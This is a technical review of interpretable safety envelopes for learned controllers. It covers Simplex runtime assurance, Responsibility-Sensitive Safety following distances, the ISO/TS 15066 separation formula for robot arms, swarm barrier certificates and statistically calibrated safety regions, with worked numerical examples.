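# Interpretable safety envelopes for learned controllers in driving, industrial and swarm robotics

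## What a safety envelope is and what makes one interpretable

A safety envelope is the set of states, actions or settings within which a machine may operate because harm there is impossible or sufficiently unlikely. Engineers define such envelopes for aircraft, factory equipment, cars and groups of mobile robots. Many of these machines now run on learned controllers, which are programs that learn how to choose a machine's actions from data or trial and error instead of following instructions written by a programmer. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the simplest form of the idea, using an automatic emergency brake as the example. The brake is safe if, whenever it acts from a state in a set S of known safe states, the car ends up in a state that is also in S.

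An envelope is interpretable when a person can read its boundary and check it. Such a boundary is usually a short condition on named quantities, such as "distance above 0.07 m and reaction time below 0.8 s". It is an open question whether people should trust a boundary that simple around a controller they cannot interpret.

### Why inspecting the controller is not enough

In *A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework*, Aksjonov and Kyrki (2022) trained a neural network to control the accelerator of a simulated car as it turned left across oncoming traffic. The network has three hidden layers of 128 units, with more than 32,000 connection weights between those layers alone. No single weight represents a speed, a gap or a traffic rule, so a reviewer cannot read through the weights like a rulebook. Aksjonov and Kyrki observe that hand-written rules dominate safety-critical systems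 because people can read them. They still wanted a network because the turn had to be safe, quick and comfortable at once, which they judged very hard to achieve with well-defined rules alone.

Testing only partly fills the gap. Rueß and Burton point out that a network's behaviour depends heavily on which training examples its designers choose, and that the partly random search used in training can leave the network wrong even on some of those examples. A small change in the input may also change the output a lot, so a passed test is weak evidence of how the network will behave in a similar situation.

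### A trusted limit around an untrusted controller

The alternative is to leave the controller opaque and put something checkable around it. The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, came out of work on industrial and defence computing. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addressed the problem that plants kept outdated control software because a faulty replacement could stop production. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote did not solve this, because upgrading a minority of the copies left the result unchanged, while upgrading a majority let a bug in the new version through. Sha and colleagues therefore checked the state of the plant instead of comparing outputs step by step. They let the new controller run, placed no condition on its internal workings, and kept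 a trusted safety controller ready to take over.

They demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright, and invited audience members to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it. This was one small, well-understood machine, and they don't say how many trials they ran. But the argument for safety does not depend on how the untrusted software works, which is the property that matters for learned controllers. Sha generalised the scheme in a 2001 article, and Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to neural controllers.

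Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the modern version. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command. A runtime monitor checks the state of the machine for an imminent violation of the boundary, while a backup controller continuously computes a safe response such as full braking. Decision logic then passes one of the two commands to the machine. In the traditional design, as Phan and colleagues note, the backup keeps control for good once it has taken over; other versions return control when the machine is back inside its envelope or has met some release condition. (In trial-and-error learning, engineers often call such a mechanism a shield.)

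The advantage is that checking the safety mechanism does not become harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the check each time they retrain that controller. In the original design, the backup controller and the decision logic must still be trustworthy, as Mehmood and colleagues (2021) explain. Their "black-box" variant does without a verified backup by looking ahead and storing a sequence of commands to fall back on. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model of the machine become invalid when the real system differs significantly from it. Rueß and Burton note that sensing today often relies on neural networks, so a trusted monitor that gets its distances from a learned camera system still depends on an untrusted component.

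### Harm that has occurred and harm that can no longer be avoided

The monitor should check whether the system can stay safe, as well as whether it is safe now. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car driving towards a wall. The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall, including one where it is two feet away at 100 miles per hour and cannot avoid a crash. The safe set contains only the states from which the car, with its actual brakes and a given controller, will stay clear of the wall for all future time. In units where the strongest braking equals 1, this means the square of the speed must not exceed twice the distance. At 8 units from the wall, a car moving at speed 4 can just stop in time, while a car moving at speed 5 will crash even though it is still in the constraint set.

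Formally, a system that starts in the safe set must never leave it, a property called forward invariance. The safe set depends on both the machine and its controller, so weaker brakes or a less aggressive backup controller would shrink it. The largest safe set that any permitted control could achieve is called the viability kernel. *Approximate Safety Enforcement Using Computed Viability Envelopes*, by Kalisiak and van de Panne, describes states outside the kernel as past a "point of no return".

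A monitor therefore has to act at the edge of the safe set, since one that triggers at the wall is too late to prevent the crash. A boundary learned from data can fail in the same way. If an analyst labels a state "safe" because no collision has happened yet, a classifier trained on those labels will accept states from which a collision is certain. Kalisiak and van de Panne avoided this by labelling each sampled state according to whether control was still possible from it. Sha and colleagues had earlier drawn a related but looser division into operational states, mishap states (where damage or injury occurs) and a buffer of hazardous states in between, some of which a system may still recover from.

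### Three places to draw the boundary

An envelope can limit a machine's settings before a run, its state during the run, or a summary computed after the run. Only the first two can prevent an accident during that run.

Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions*, simulated 20 small wheeled robots that shuttled across a square in crossing streams. They varied three settings of the navigation program between runs: the safety margin the robots keep from obstacles, the time over which they steer clear of collisions, and the smoothness of their motion. An operator can use a boundary on these settings to reject a run before it starts, for example because the margin is too small, but the boundary offers no protection once the robots are moving. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic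 Safety Assurance* (2025) raises this problem for vehicle platoons, in which vehicles follow one another at short, automatically controlled gaps. Speed limits and other static parameters may be insufficient when road conditions change, and the paper argues for detecting unfamiliar inputs at runtime.

Only a boundary on the current state can stop an accident that is already developing. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) reports a simulated experiment in which all 720 runs ended with collisions when there was no safety filter on the drones' moves, and none did with the filter. Across all experiments with the paper's own controller, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs, each time for one or two time steps and by under 1% of a drone's diameter. In all five, the filter had repeatedly found no safe move left and had used the least bad one.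 Four of the five were jams in swarms of 150 or 300 drones. A runtime boundary protects a machine only while a safe option remains, so it has to act before harm becomes unavoidable.

Toscano-Duran and colleagues also tried a retrospective boundary. At each of 2,000 time steps they computed persistent entropy, which is high when the robots are spread evenly over the floor and low when they bunch together. They then took its mean, its median and two measures of its variation over the whole run. Low averages were associated with collisions. But the average can be computed only after all 200 simulated seconds, when any collision has already happened. Such a summary can help explain an accident or protect a later run. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a testbed where outside users run experiments on a real robot swarm. A safety score computed from a finished simulation of each experiment determines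 whether the experiment may run on the hardware without additional online protection. One could also compute entropy over the last few seconds while the robots move, but that would be a different boundary and would need its own test.

Boundaries also differ in when their thresholds were chosen, regardless of where they sit. Some rules are fixed before the runs used to test them, with quantities and thresholds taken from a model, a standard or a test design. Others take their quantities and thresholds from the outcomes of completed runs. The settings boundary in the robot study is one of these derived rules. An operator could apply it before a run, but its thresholds come from earlier collisions. With enough candidate quantities, an analyst can often find a threshold that separates the recorded crashes from the other runs, so a derived rule needs testing on new runs before anyone relies on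 it.

### What a person can read

Toscano-Duran and colleagues write each interpretable rule as several conditions joined by "and", each of which confines one quantity to an interval. How easy the whole boundary is to check depends on the number of rules and the quantities they use, as well as on how short each rule is. Their rule-learning program produced 8 rules from the three settings and 20 from the entropy summaries. A technician can verify a margin in metres with a tape measure, but would need some topology to understand a threshold on mean persistent entropy.

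A rule may also approximate a boundary rather than define it. The same study then fitted a classifier with a curved boundary, adjusted it to limit its errors, and extracted short rules that describe its behaviour around particular cases. A reviewer who checks those rules is checking an approximation, and any statistical guarantee for the fitted region does not automatically apply to the rules. But a boundary can be clear without a written formula. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state to check whether it still works. Most people can understand the question "Could the car stop from here?", even if answering it takes a computer.

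### Counting the errors

Two numbers measure how well a boundary separates safe from unsafe cases. The false-safe rate is the share of unsafe cases that the boundary classifies as safe. Coverage is the share of safe cases that it classifies as safe. The table uses invented counts for 1,000 runs.

| | Boundary calls the run safe | Boundary calls the run unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 480 | 120 | 600 |
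| Collision | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The false-safe rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Coverage is 480 out of 600, or 80%. Both measures are necessary because an envelope that admits nothing has a false-safe rate of zero. *Generalized Regressive Motion* (2015), on a visual cue for collision avoidance, gives the example of agents that stop at the slightest sign of the cue, which would be perfectly safe from collisions but unable to move.

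The same 20 dangerous runs give different percentages with different denominators. Toscano-Duran and colleagues want a region in which the probability that an admitted case is unsafe stays below a chosen level; here that probability is 20 out of 500, or 4%. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same quantity in words, but its formula bounds the probability that a case is both unsafe and admitted, which is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. The choice of denominator matters most when accidents are rare. Suppose only 10 runs in 1,000 were unsafe and the boundary kept its 5% false-safe rate and 80% coverage. The unsafe share of admitted runs would fall from 4% to below 0.1%, even though the boundary was no better at separating safe runs from unsafe ones.

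Names cause a further difficulty, since authors disagree on which class to call positive. For Toscano-Duran and colleagues the positive class is "no collision", so the dangerous error is a false positive. Kalisiak and van de Panne likewise call an unsafe state that passes as viable a false positive. In *Edge-Assisted ML-Aided Uncertainty-Aware Vehicle Collision Avoidance at Urban Intersections* (2024) a collision is the positive class and a missed collision is a false negative, and Hobbs and colleagues follow that usage for collision warnings. "Zero false negatives" is thus excellent news about safety in the intersection study, and in the robot study it would only mean that the boundary turned away no safe run. From here on, false-safe rate always refers to unsafe cases called safe and coverage to safe cases admitted, whatever the original authors call them. (Statisticians also use "coverage"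 for how often a set of predictions contains the true answer, which is another quantity.)

### A learned controller or a learned boundary

When a paper's title mentions both "machine learning" and "safety region", the region often does not enclose a learned controller. *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026) does pair a learned controller with a hand-written boundary. A trained policy proposes lane changes, and a check permits only those that leave at least 2.5 seconds to a collision with vehicles in the target lane. All three learning methods in the study had no collisions in 100 simulated test episodes. The paper credits a layered design that includes a separate controller for following distance and an arbiter for simultaneous merges, so the result does not show how much the 2.5-second rule contributed.

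Toscano-Duran and colleagues reverse this arrangement. Their robots follow a hand-written navigation method modelled on how pedestrians walk, and only the boundary is learned from data. In Kalisiak and van de Panne's driving example, a human steers and the boundary is again learned. Much of the evidence on interpretable envelopes comes from studies like these, where the boundary is learned but the controller is not, and it should be applied to learned controllers with some care. A hand-written program may have a handful of settings with known meanings, and sampling them can show a good part of what the robots will do. A trained network has no such short list, and retraining may change its behaviour while every setting an operator can see stays the same. These studies can show that collision data yield an accurate and readable boundary, but finding out whether it would hold around a learned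 controller takes a separate test.

The available evidence includes proofs, which hold for every state of a mathematical model, and statistical guarantees for boundaries fitted to data. It also includes simulation studies, tests on physical machines, experiments in which people try to check a boundary, and operating records of deployed systems.

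## Proofs from a model: limits fixed in advance

To prove something about a safety envelope, an engineer needs a model of the machine and its surroundings, usually a few equations of motion plus some assumed limits, such as how hard a car can brake or how fast a person walks. Engineers can derive the envelope's boundary from this model before recording any runs. Driving, industrial arms and robot swarms each have a well-known limit of this kind. Each limit is based on a version of the question about the car and the wall, which is whether the machine could still stop in time.

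The driving limit came out of doubts that test mileage could show a self-driving car to be safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the risk of a fatal accident with a human driver at one in a million per hour. They assumed that society would want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer, and calculated that showing this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after changing even one line of the planning software. They also proved that a system with one accident every N hours on average has at least a 13% chance of getting through N hours of testing without any. They did not think simulated miles would solve the problem, because a simulator can predict accidents correctly for one version of the software and still be wrong about the next, which may do something odd that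 confuses human drivers.

### The following distance of a car

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed an alternative called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which expresses the legal duty of care in mathematics. No rule can guarantee zero accidents, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop the others from hitting it. RSS instead requires that a car never cause an accident and that it leave room for reasonable mistakes by others. The model is built on five familiar driving rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

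The rule about the car in front is the simplest to derive. Two cars drive forward in one lane, the rear car at speed v and the front car at speed w. The front car suddenly brakes at a rate of at most B. The rear car has a response time ρ, during which, in the worst case, it accelerates at a rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b until it stops.

- During the response time the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v + aρ.
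- Braking from that speed takes it another (v + aρ)² / 2b.
- The front car covers w² / 2B before it stops.

The gap between the bumpers has to make up the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The formula compares only the two stopping points, which is enough as long as b is smaller than B. In that case, once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

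The table gives the required gap between two cars travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), for two assumptions about the rear car's brakes. In both cases, the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 3 m/s² and the front car can brake at 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance, in metres | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time at 30 m/s | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.4 | 0.4 |
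| Own braking distance from 31.5 m/s | 124.0 | 82.7 |
| Less the front car's braking distance | −56.3 | −56.3 |
| Required gap | about 83 | about 42 |

The two columns differ only in the braking assumed for the rear car, which halves the gap from 2.8 seconds of travel to 1.4. If the designer assumes 6 m/s² but the car keeping the 42 m gap brakes at only 4 m/s², it can hit the stopped car in front at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. If the braking assumed for the car in front (B) grows without limit, the required gap in the left column rises to 139 m, because the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic could not flow under such a rule.

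RSS pairs the safe distance with a "proper response", because the distance alone does not keep the car safe. Once the gap becomes too short, the rear car may still accelerate by no more than a during the response time ρ. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the gap is too short. The proof is by induction over time, starting at a moment when the gap is safe. A collision cannot happen before the gap becomes unsafe, and once it does, the proper response either restores the safe gap or stops the car without contact. Either way the car reaches another safe moment, and the same argument applies from there.

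In heavier traffic, the car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each neighbouring vehicle and obeys the strictest one. This works because the rules assign responsibility so that a car doesn't have to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it did, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to accelerate and brake at once, and the pair-by-pair proof would fail.

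*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this reasoning with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It proved that the rule for distances along the lane prevents collisions and is optimal. It also derived monitors from the formal model to measure whether simulated cars move as the model assumes. A machine-checked proof leaves little doubt about the algebra, but it does not establish whether the values of a, b, B and ρ are correct.

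### The separation distance of an industrial arm

Factories have a similar distance rule for robot arms that share a space with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) traces how it entered the standards. The 2011 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, did not address collaborative robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification, covered them in 2016. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates part of that specification and places the separation formulas in a normative annex, which sets out requirements a robot cell must meet to conform to the standard.

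The rule applies to a mode called speed and separation monitoring, in which the moving robot must not touch anyone. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the specification's definition of the protective separation distance: the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. It is a sum of six terms:

Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

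The table's example uses invented values. An arm moving at 1.5 m/s takes 0.1 s to react, then slows at 5 m/s² and stops after another 0.3 s.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.15 m |
| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 1.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.225 m |
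| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| Zd | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.08 m |
| Zr | Error in the known position of the robot | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | about 1.22 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the total. If the sensors do not measure the person's speed, the engineer must assume 1.6 m/s, as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes, and that the person walks straight towards the robot throughout. The car formula subtracts a braking distance for the other party, but this one subtracts nothing for the person, because a worker walking towards a robot has no duty to avoid it.

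A designer can also turn the formula round and ask how fast the robot may move at a given separation S. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the solution, with H for the person's speed, T for the reaction time, a for the robot's deceleration and C now standing for all the measurement allowances together:

maximum speed = √(H² + (aT)² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − H

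For the arm in the table, the speed limit is 0.87 m/s when a person is 0.8 m away. At 0.36 m the limit is zero, so the arm must already have stopped. Expressed as a speed limit that depends on distance, the rule is a runtime boundary on the machine's state. The same sum of reaction distance, braking distance and measurement error would give a margin for small mobile robots.

### The barrier function of a robot swarm

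In a swarm nobody is the rear car. Two robots can approach each other from any direction, and both of them can take evasive action. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, handled this with a barrier function, a number calculated from the current state that stays at zero or above as long as the state is safe. (The three published a journal paper on barrier certificates for robot teams in 2017.) For two robots at distance d, closing at speed c, it is

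h = √(2(A₁ + A₂)(d − D)) − c

where A₁ and A₂ are the strongest accelerations the two robots can produce and D is the distance they must keep. The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop at distance D if both brake as hard as they can. So h is simply the speed they have to spare.

One of their experiments combined small robots that can accelerate at 2.0 m/s² with a large one limited to 0.5 m/s². Suppose a small and a large robot are 1.3 m apart and must stay at least 0.5 m apart. The square root is then 2 m/s, so if they are closing at 1.2 m/s, they have a margin of 0.8 m/s.

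A crude filter could wait until h reached zero and then apply full braking. Wang and colleagues instead limit how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh³

The designer chooses the constant γ. With γ set to 1, the pair in the example may use up its spare speed at no more than 0.51 m/s per second. When only 0.2 m/s is left, the limit is 0.008 m/s per second, and when h reaches zero it may not fall any further. A system that starts in the safe set and satisfies the condition therefore never leaves it, which is forward invariance. The condition hardly restricts the robots when they are far from danger, and it tightens smoothly as they come together.

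For each pair of robots the condition becomes a linear inequality in their accelerations. This makes the last step a small, standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve while the robots move. The robots' own controllers request accelerations û₁, û₂ and so on. The program looks for accelerations u₁, u₂ and so on that minimise

|u₁ − û₁|² + |u₂ − û₂|² + …

while satisfying the inequality for every pair and staying within each robot's acceleration limit. If the requests already satisfy all the inequalities, the program returns them unchanged. Otherwise it finds the nearest set of commands that does. This is a shield that adjusts the proposed command instead of handing over to a backup controller. On *The Robotarium*, visiting researchers' code plays the part of the untrusted controller, and the certificates alter its commands only when a collision is imminent.

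Solving one problem for the whole swarm takes more communication and computing power as the swarm grows. Wang and colleagues therefore also split each inequality between the two robots in proportion to their agility. In the example, the small robot would take 80% of the acceleration-dependent share and the large one 20%. They proved that robots can also use different values of γ. A robot with a larger value keeps going while its neighbours move around it, and Wang and colleagues compare this to traffic giving way to an ambulance. They ran simulations with six robots and a trial with four physical ones.

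### What the proofs take for granted

A proof of this kind applies to any controller and covers combinations of speed and distance that no one has tested, provided something reliable enforces the response at the boundary. If its premises hold, the collisions it excludes cannot happen. But the premises are claims about roads, brakes, sensors and people, and the derivation does not show that they are true.

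Accurate sensing is the hardest assumption for a learned system to meet. The RSS formula takes the gap and both speeds as known. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a separate model of sensing errors, in which at least two independent subsystems can detect any object, and argued that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support the one-in-a-billion target. They therefore rely on statistical evidence for sensing, though they rejected it as impractical for driving decisions. The smaller amount of data is enough only if the subsystems fail independently, which would not hold if heavy snow defeated two kinds of sensor at once. The factory rule does account for sensing errors, reserving distance for them through C, Zd and Zr, but an engineer still has to set those values. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a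 system that uses deep learning to locate people near an arm and adjusts the arm's speed accordingly. In such a cell, Zd has to cover the network's error in locating a person. A fixed allowance of 8 cm offers no protection if the network fails to detect the person at all.

Braking capacity varies too. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examined applying RSS to real vehicles and concluded that variable and uncertain conditions make it hard to guarantee safety while leaving the car reasonable freedom to drive. One set of values for all weather must suit the worst road in the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions the car is built for. The alternative is to divide that domain into small parts with their own values, so that a dry motorway gets a shorter gap than an icy lane. But the car must then identify which part it is in, and the paper treats the chance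 of error as a separate source of risk.

Other people and machines must also behave as the model assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that if the front car brakes harder than B, the proof no longer holds and there might be an accident. The rear car has no way of knowing the front car's true braking power. In the example, a worker who runs at 3 m/s instead of walking at 1.6 m/s would need 0.56 m more separation, which the fixed rule does not reserve. The swarm limit depends on others more than either of these, because it assumes that both robots brake. When the small and large robots are 1.3 m apart and closing at 2 m/s, they can just stop in the 0.8 m available if both brake. If the small one carries straight on without braking, the large one would need 4 m.

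The last premise is that a safe command always exists. This holds in the simplest RSS case, because a car with a safe gap can always brake, and it holds for an arm, which can stop. In a swarm, the inequalities for different neighbours can contradict one another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may have no solution in crowded situations. Their theorem covers only robots whose commands satisfy every inequality, so it gives no guarantee in those cases. The barrier function still helps after a violation by pulling the robots back towards the safe set, but it does not prevent the violation. The overlapping drones in the simulated swarm described earlier had the same problem. Wang and colleagues also report deadlocks, in which robots with conflicting goals stay safe but never finish their task.

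### The complaint that derived limits are too cautious

Engineers who use these rules complain mostly that they limit performance. *Assessment of the RSS Model Suitability using Graph Neural Network* (Ahn and Kim, 2022) compared RSS with recorded driving and found that it can reserve more space than safety requires, which could affect traffic flow. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. They named ISO/TS 15066 most often. The same paper describes laboratory and simulation work by Scalera and colleagues, whose adjustable safety zones cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed version of the ISO rule. That figure is a best case with idealised sensing,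 so the reduction in a real factory should be smaller.

The formulas are cautious because each assumes several worst cases at once. In the car example, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is accelerating, and the rear car then brakes only moderately. Each of these may be uncommon, and the combination is rarer still. The formula contains no probabilities, so it requires the same gap whether the combination occurs weekly or once in a century.

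Defenders of derived limits can reply that anyone who dislikes the answer can find the premise responsible and dispute it. A critic of the 83 m gap, for example, can challenge the 4 m/s² with brake tests. A reader can also start from the premises and find a problem in the answer with simple arithmetic, as the worked example in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* shows. It describes a robot moving at up to 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm, and calculates a separation of 0.236 m before allowing for errors in the person's position or for hands reaching into the sensing field. But a robot that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms travels 250 mm. Unless this arm loses nearly all its speed in the first moments of braking, or someone measured its stopping distance at a lower speed, the separation should be about 0.44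 m.

A reader who can see which premise makes a rule strict still needs measurements to tell whether that premise is too strict. The reply also applies only to readers who are allowed to see the numbers.

Bajrami and colleagues found a way to reduce lost time without changing the worst-case assumptions. In the factory cells they studied, a laser scanner stops the robot whenever someone enters a protective field. A large field lets the robot run fast, but passers-by stop it often, while a small field causes fewer stops but forces the robot to move slowly or brake harshly. Every candidate field must satisfy the worst-case formula, including the walking speed of 1.6 m/s, and the best choice depends on how many people walk past. A camera recorded people's movements over several shifts, and a program replayed them against each candidate field and recommended the one that would lose the least time.

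In one cell the recommended safety distance was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across two working cells at two companies. This is a small sample, and outsiders cannot check the data because of confidentiality agreements. The safety argument does not depend on those data, because a safety engineer reviews each recommendation and puts it through the normal acceptance procedure, and the camera has no connection to the robot's controls. If the camera miscounts, the resulting field may be less productive, but it still satisfies the formula. The team still could not recruit any other companies, and the participating firms were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, since every change requires a new risk assessment.

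### Where the numbers come from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the RSS parameters because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another. Regulators could do so in type-approval rules. In the meantime, developers have chosen their own values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open software library that implements RSS, describes its values as suggestions that are open for discussion and may change at any time.

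The main standard on the subject is IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), which has since been amended. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. Developers have to state their assumptions, so critics can dispute them. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding and validating values for the assumptions. According to IEEE's working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

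Many developers derive the values from recorded traffic. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli and colleagues, proposes a method for calibrating RSS on naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people's everyday driving. In Arizona, IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* project, whose members include Mobileye, aims to use existing American recordings to set values for a group of safety measures. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for forecasting the motion of other vehicles, infers acceleration and braking limits for each scene from the past movements of the vehicles in it, partly to make RSS less conservative.

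Calibrating the rule from recordings makes it depend on data, although it was supposed to be fixed in advance. The rule's form still comes from a proof that holds for any permissible values, but whether it protects anyone on a particular road now depends on whether the recordings contain the relevant behaviour. Ten seconds of gentle cruising show very little about how hard a car can brake. Recordings also include drivers' bad habits, and many drivers follow too closely. If a developer calibrates the rule to match them, it will seem less cautious, but this does not show that following so closely is safe.

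In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the IEEE 2846 method to almost three hours of drone footage from a university campus in Aachen, covering 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. For each scenario, they took the most extreme value in the footage as the bound. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the vehicle in front was 2.01 m/s², a quarter of the 8 m/s² in the worked example. They warn that some of their bounds are based on too few cases, such as the three in which a pedestrian walked along the road ahead of a car. Other values look doubtful even with more cases. In 73 encounters with cyclists alongside a car, the bound on sideways speed towards the car was zero, although the same cyclists wandered by up to 0.66 m within their lane.

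The required gap depends heavily on how hard the car in front can brake. At the campus speed limit of 50 km/h, with the other values from the left column of the worked example, RSS requires a gap of about 25 m if that car can brake at 8 m/s². If it could brake no harder than 2.01 m/s², a gap of a little over 2 m would be enough. (The RSS formula returns zero here, which is wrong, because its proof requires the front car's braking limit to exceed the rear car's.) Certad and colleagues do not propose driving that close, but a developer who copied their bound into a following rule would leave no room for an emergency stop by the car in front. The footage apparently contained no emergency stops.

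More footage would help, since the highest value observed can only rise as recordings accumulate. Until it reaches the true limit, the estimate is too low, and whether that is dangerous depends on the rule. Wang and colleagues also estimate a limit from observation. When a neighbour's maximum acceleration is unknown, the robot starts from a low estimate and raises it as it observes harder acceleration. A low estimate is safe here because the robot relies on less help from its neighbour than it could get. A low estimate of the front car's braking limit is unsafe because the follower prepares for gentler braking than it may face. Developers who take a braking bound from traffic data should therefore test it on new recordings that include emergency stops.

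## Statistical guarantees for boundaries learned from data

Engineers often have no usable model of how a machine fails, but they can record runs, label each one safe or unsafe, and have a program learn a boundary between the two. The learned boundary will make mistakes, and training alone does not limit how many. To bound the probability of one kind of error, engineers hold out some labelled runs as a calibration set and use them only to decide how cautious the boundary should be. This guarantee is weaker than a proof from a model, but it does not require equations of motion.

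### Moving the boundary with one number

A classifier usually computes a score for each case and compares it with zero. Carlevaro and colleagues treat a negative score as safe. They make the classifier adjustable (their word is "scalable") by adding the same number ρ to every score:

f(x, ρ) = f̂(x) + ρ

Here x is the case, such as the three settings of a robot's navigation program, and f̂(x) is its original score. Raising ρ pushes more scores above zero, so the safe region shrinks, and lowering ρ makes it grow. Changing ρ shifts a straight boundary sideways and expands or contracts a curved one, without retraining the classifier.

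Every case has a tipping point, the value of ρ that puts it exactly on the boundary. A run with a score of −0.3 has a tipping point of 0.3 and stays inside the safe region as long as ρ is below that. Calibration uses these values:

1. Collect n labelled runs that played no part in training.
2. Pick out the unsafe ones and compute their tipping points.
3. Sort these from largest to smallest. The classifier's worst mistakes come first, because they are the unsafe runs that look safest to it.
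4. Set ρ to the r-th value on the list, which leaves r − 1 unsafe runs inside the region.

If the list begins 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and r is 3, the offset is 0.4 and two unsafe runs remain inside. The safe runs do not affect the offset, but they show how much usable space is left.

### What the theorem proves and how much data it needs

The engineer chooses a risk level ε and a small probability δ that the calibration set will turn out to be misleading. Carlevaro and colleagues prove that if

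n ≥ (7.47 / ε) × ln(1/δ)

and r is εn/2, rounded up, then with probability at least 1 − δ the region satisfies

Pr(a new run is unsafe and inside the region) ≤ ε

The result is called a probabilistic safety region. Because the regions for different offsets are nested, we can prove the guarantee by considering only the one whose true error is exactly ε. Calibration can produce a larger region, with error above ε, only if fewer than r of the n runs are both unsafe and inside the ε-error region. The expected number of such runs is εn, so finding fewer than half that many is very unlikely, and the formula makes n large enough to keep the chance below δ.

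For a risk of 10% and a δ of one in a million, ln(1/δ) is 13.8 and the formula gives about 1,030 runs. The offset then leaves 51 unsafe runs inside, or 5% of the calibration set.

| Risk level ε | Runs needed for δ = 5% | Runs needed for δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 224 | about 1,030 |
| 0.01 | about 2,240 | about 10,300 |
| 0.001 | about 22,400 | about 103,000 |

Lowering the risk bound takes far more data than raising the confidence level. In *Ensuring Safe Social Navigation via Explainable Probabilistic and Conformal Safety Regions*, Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues simulated a fleet of small robots in five-minute runs. On real robots, 1,030 such runs would take less than four days of continuous operation, and 103,000 would take almost a year.

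Fewer runs than the formula gives can be enough. With r set to 1, no unsafe calibration run is allowed inside the region, and 132 runs are enough for a risk of 10% at the same δ. But a single unsafe run then determines the whole boundary, and if that run is an outlier or mislabelled, the region may shrink to almost nothing. The larger sample given by the formula makes the region more usable.

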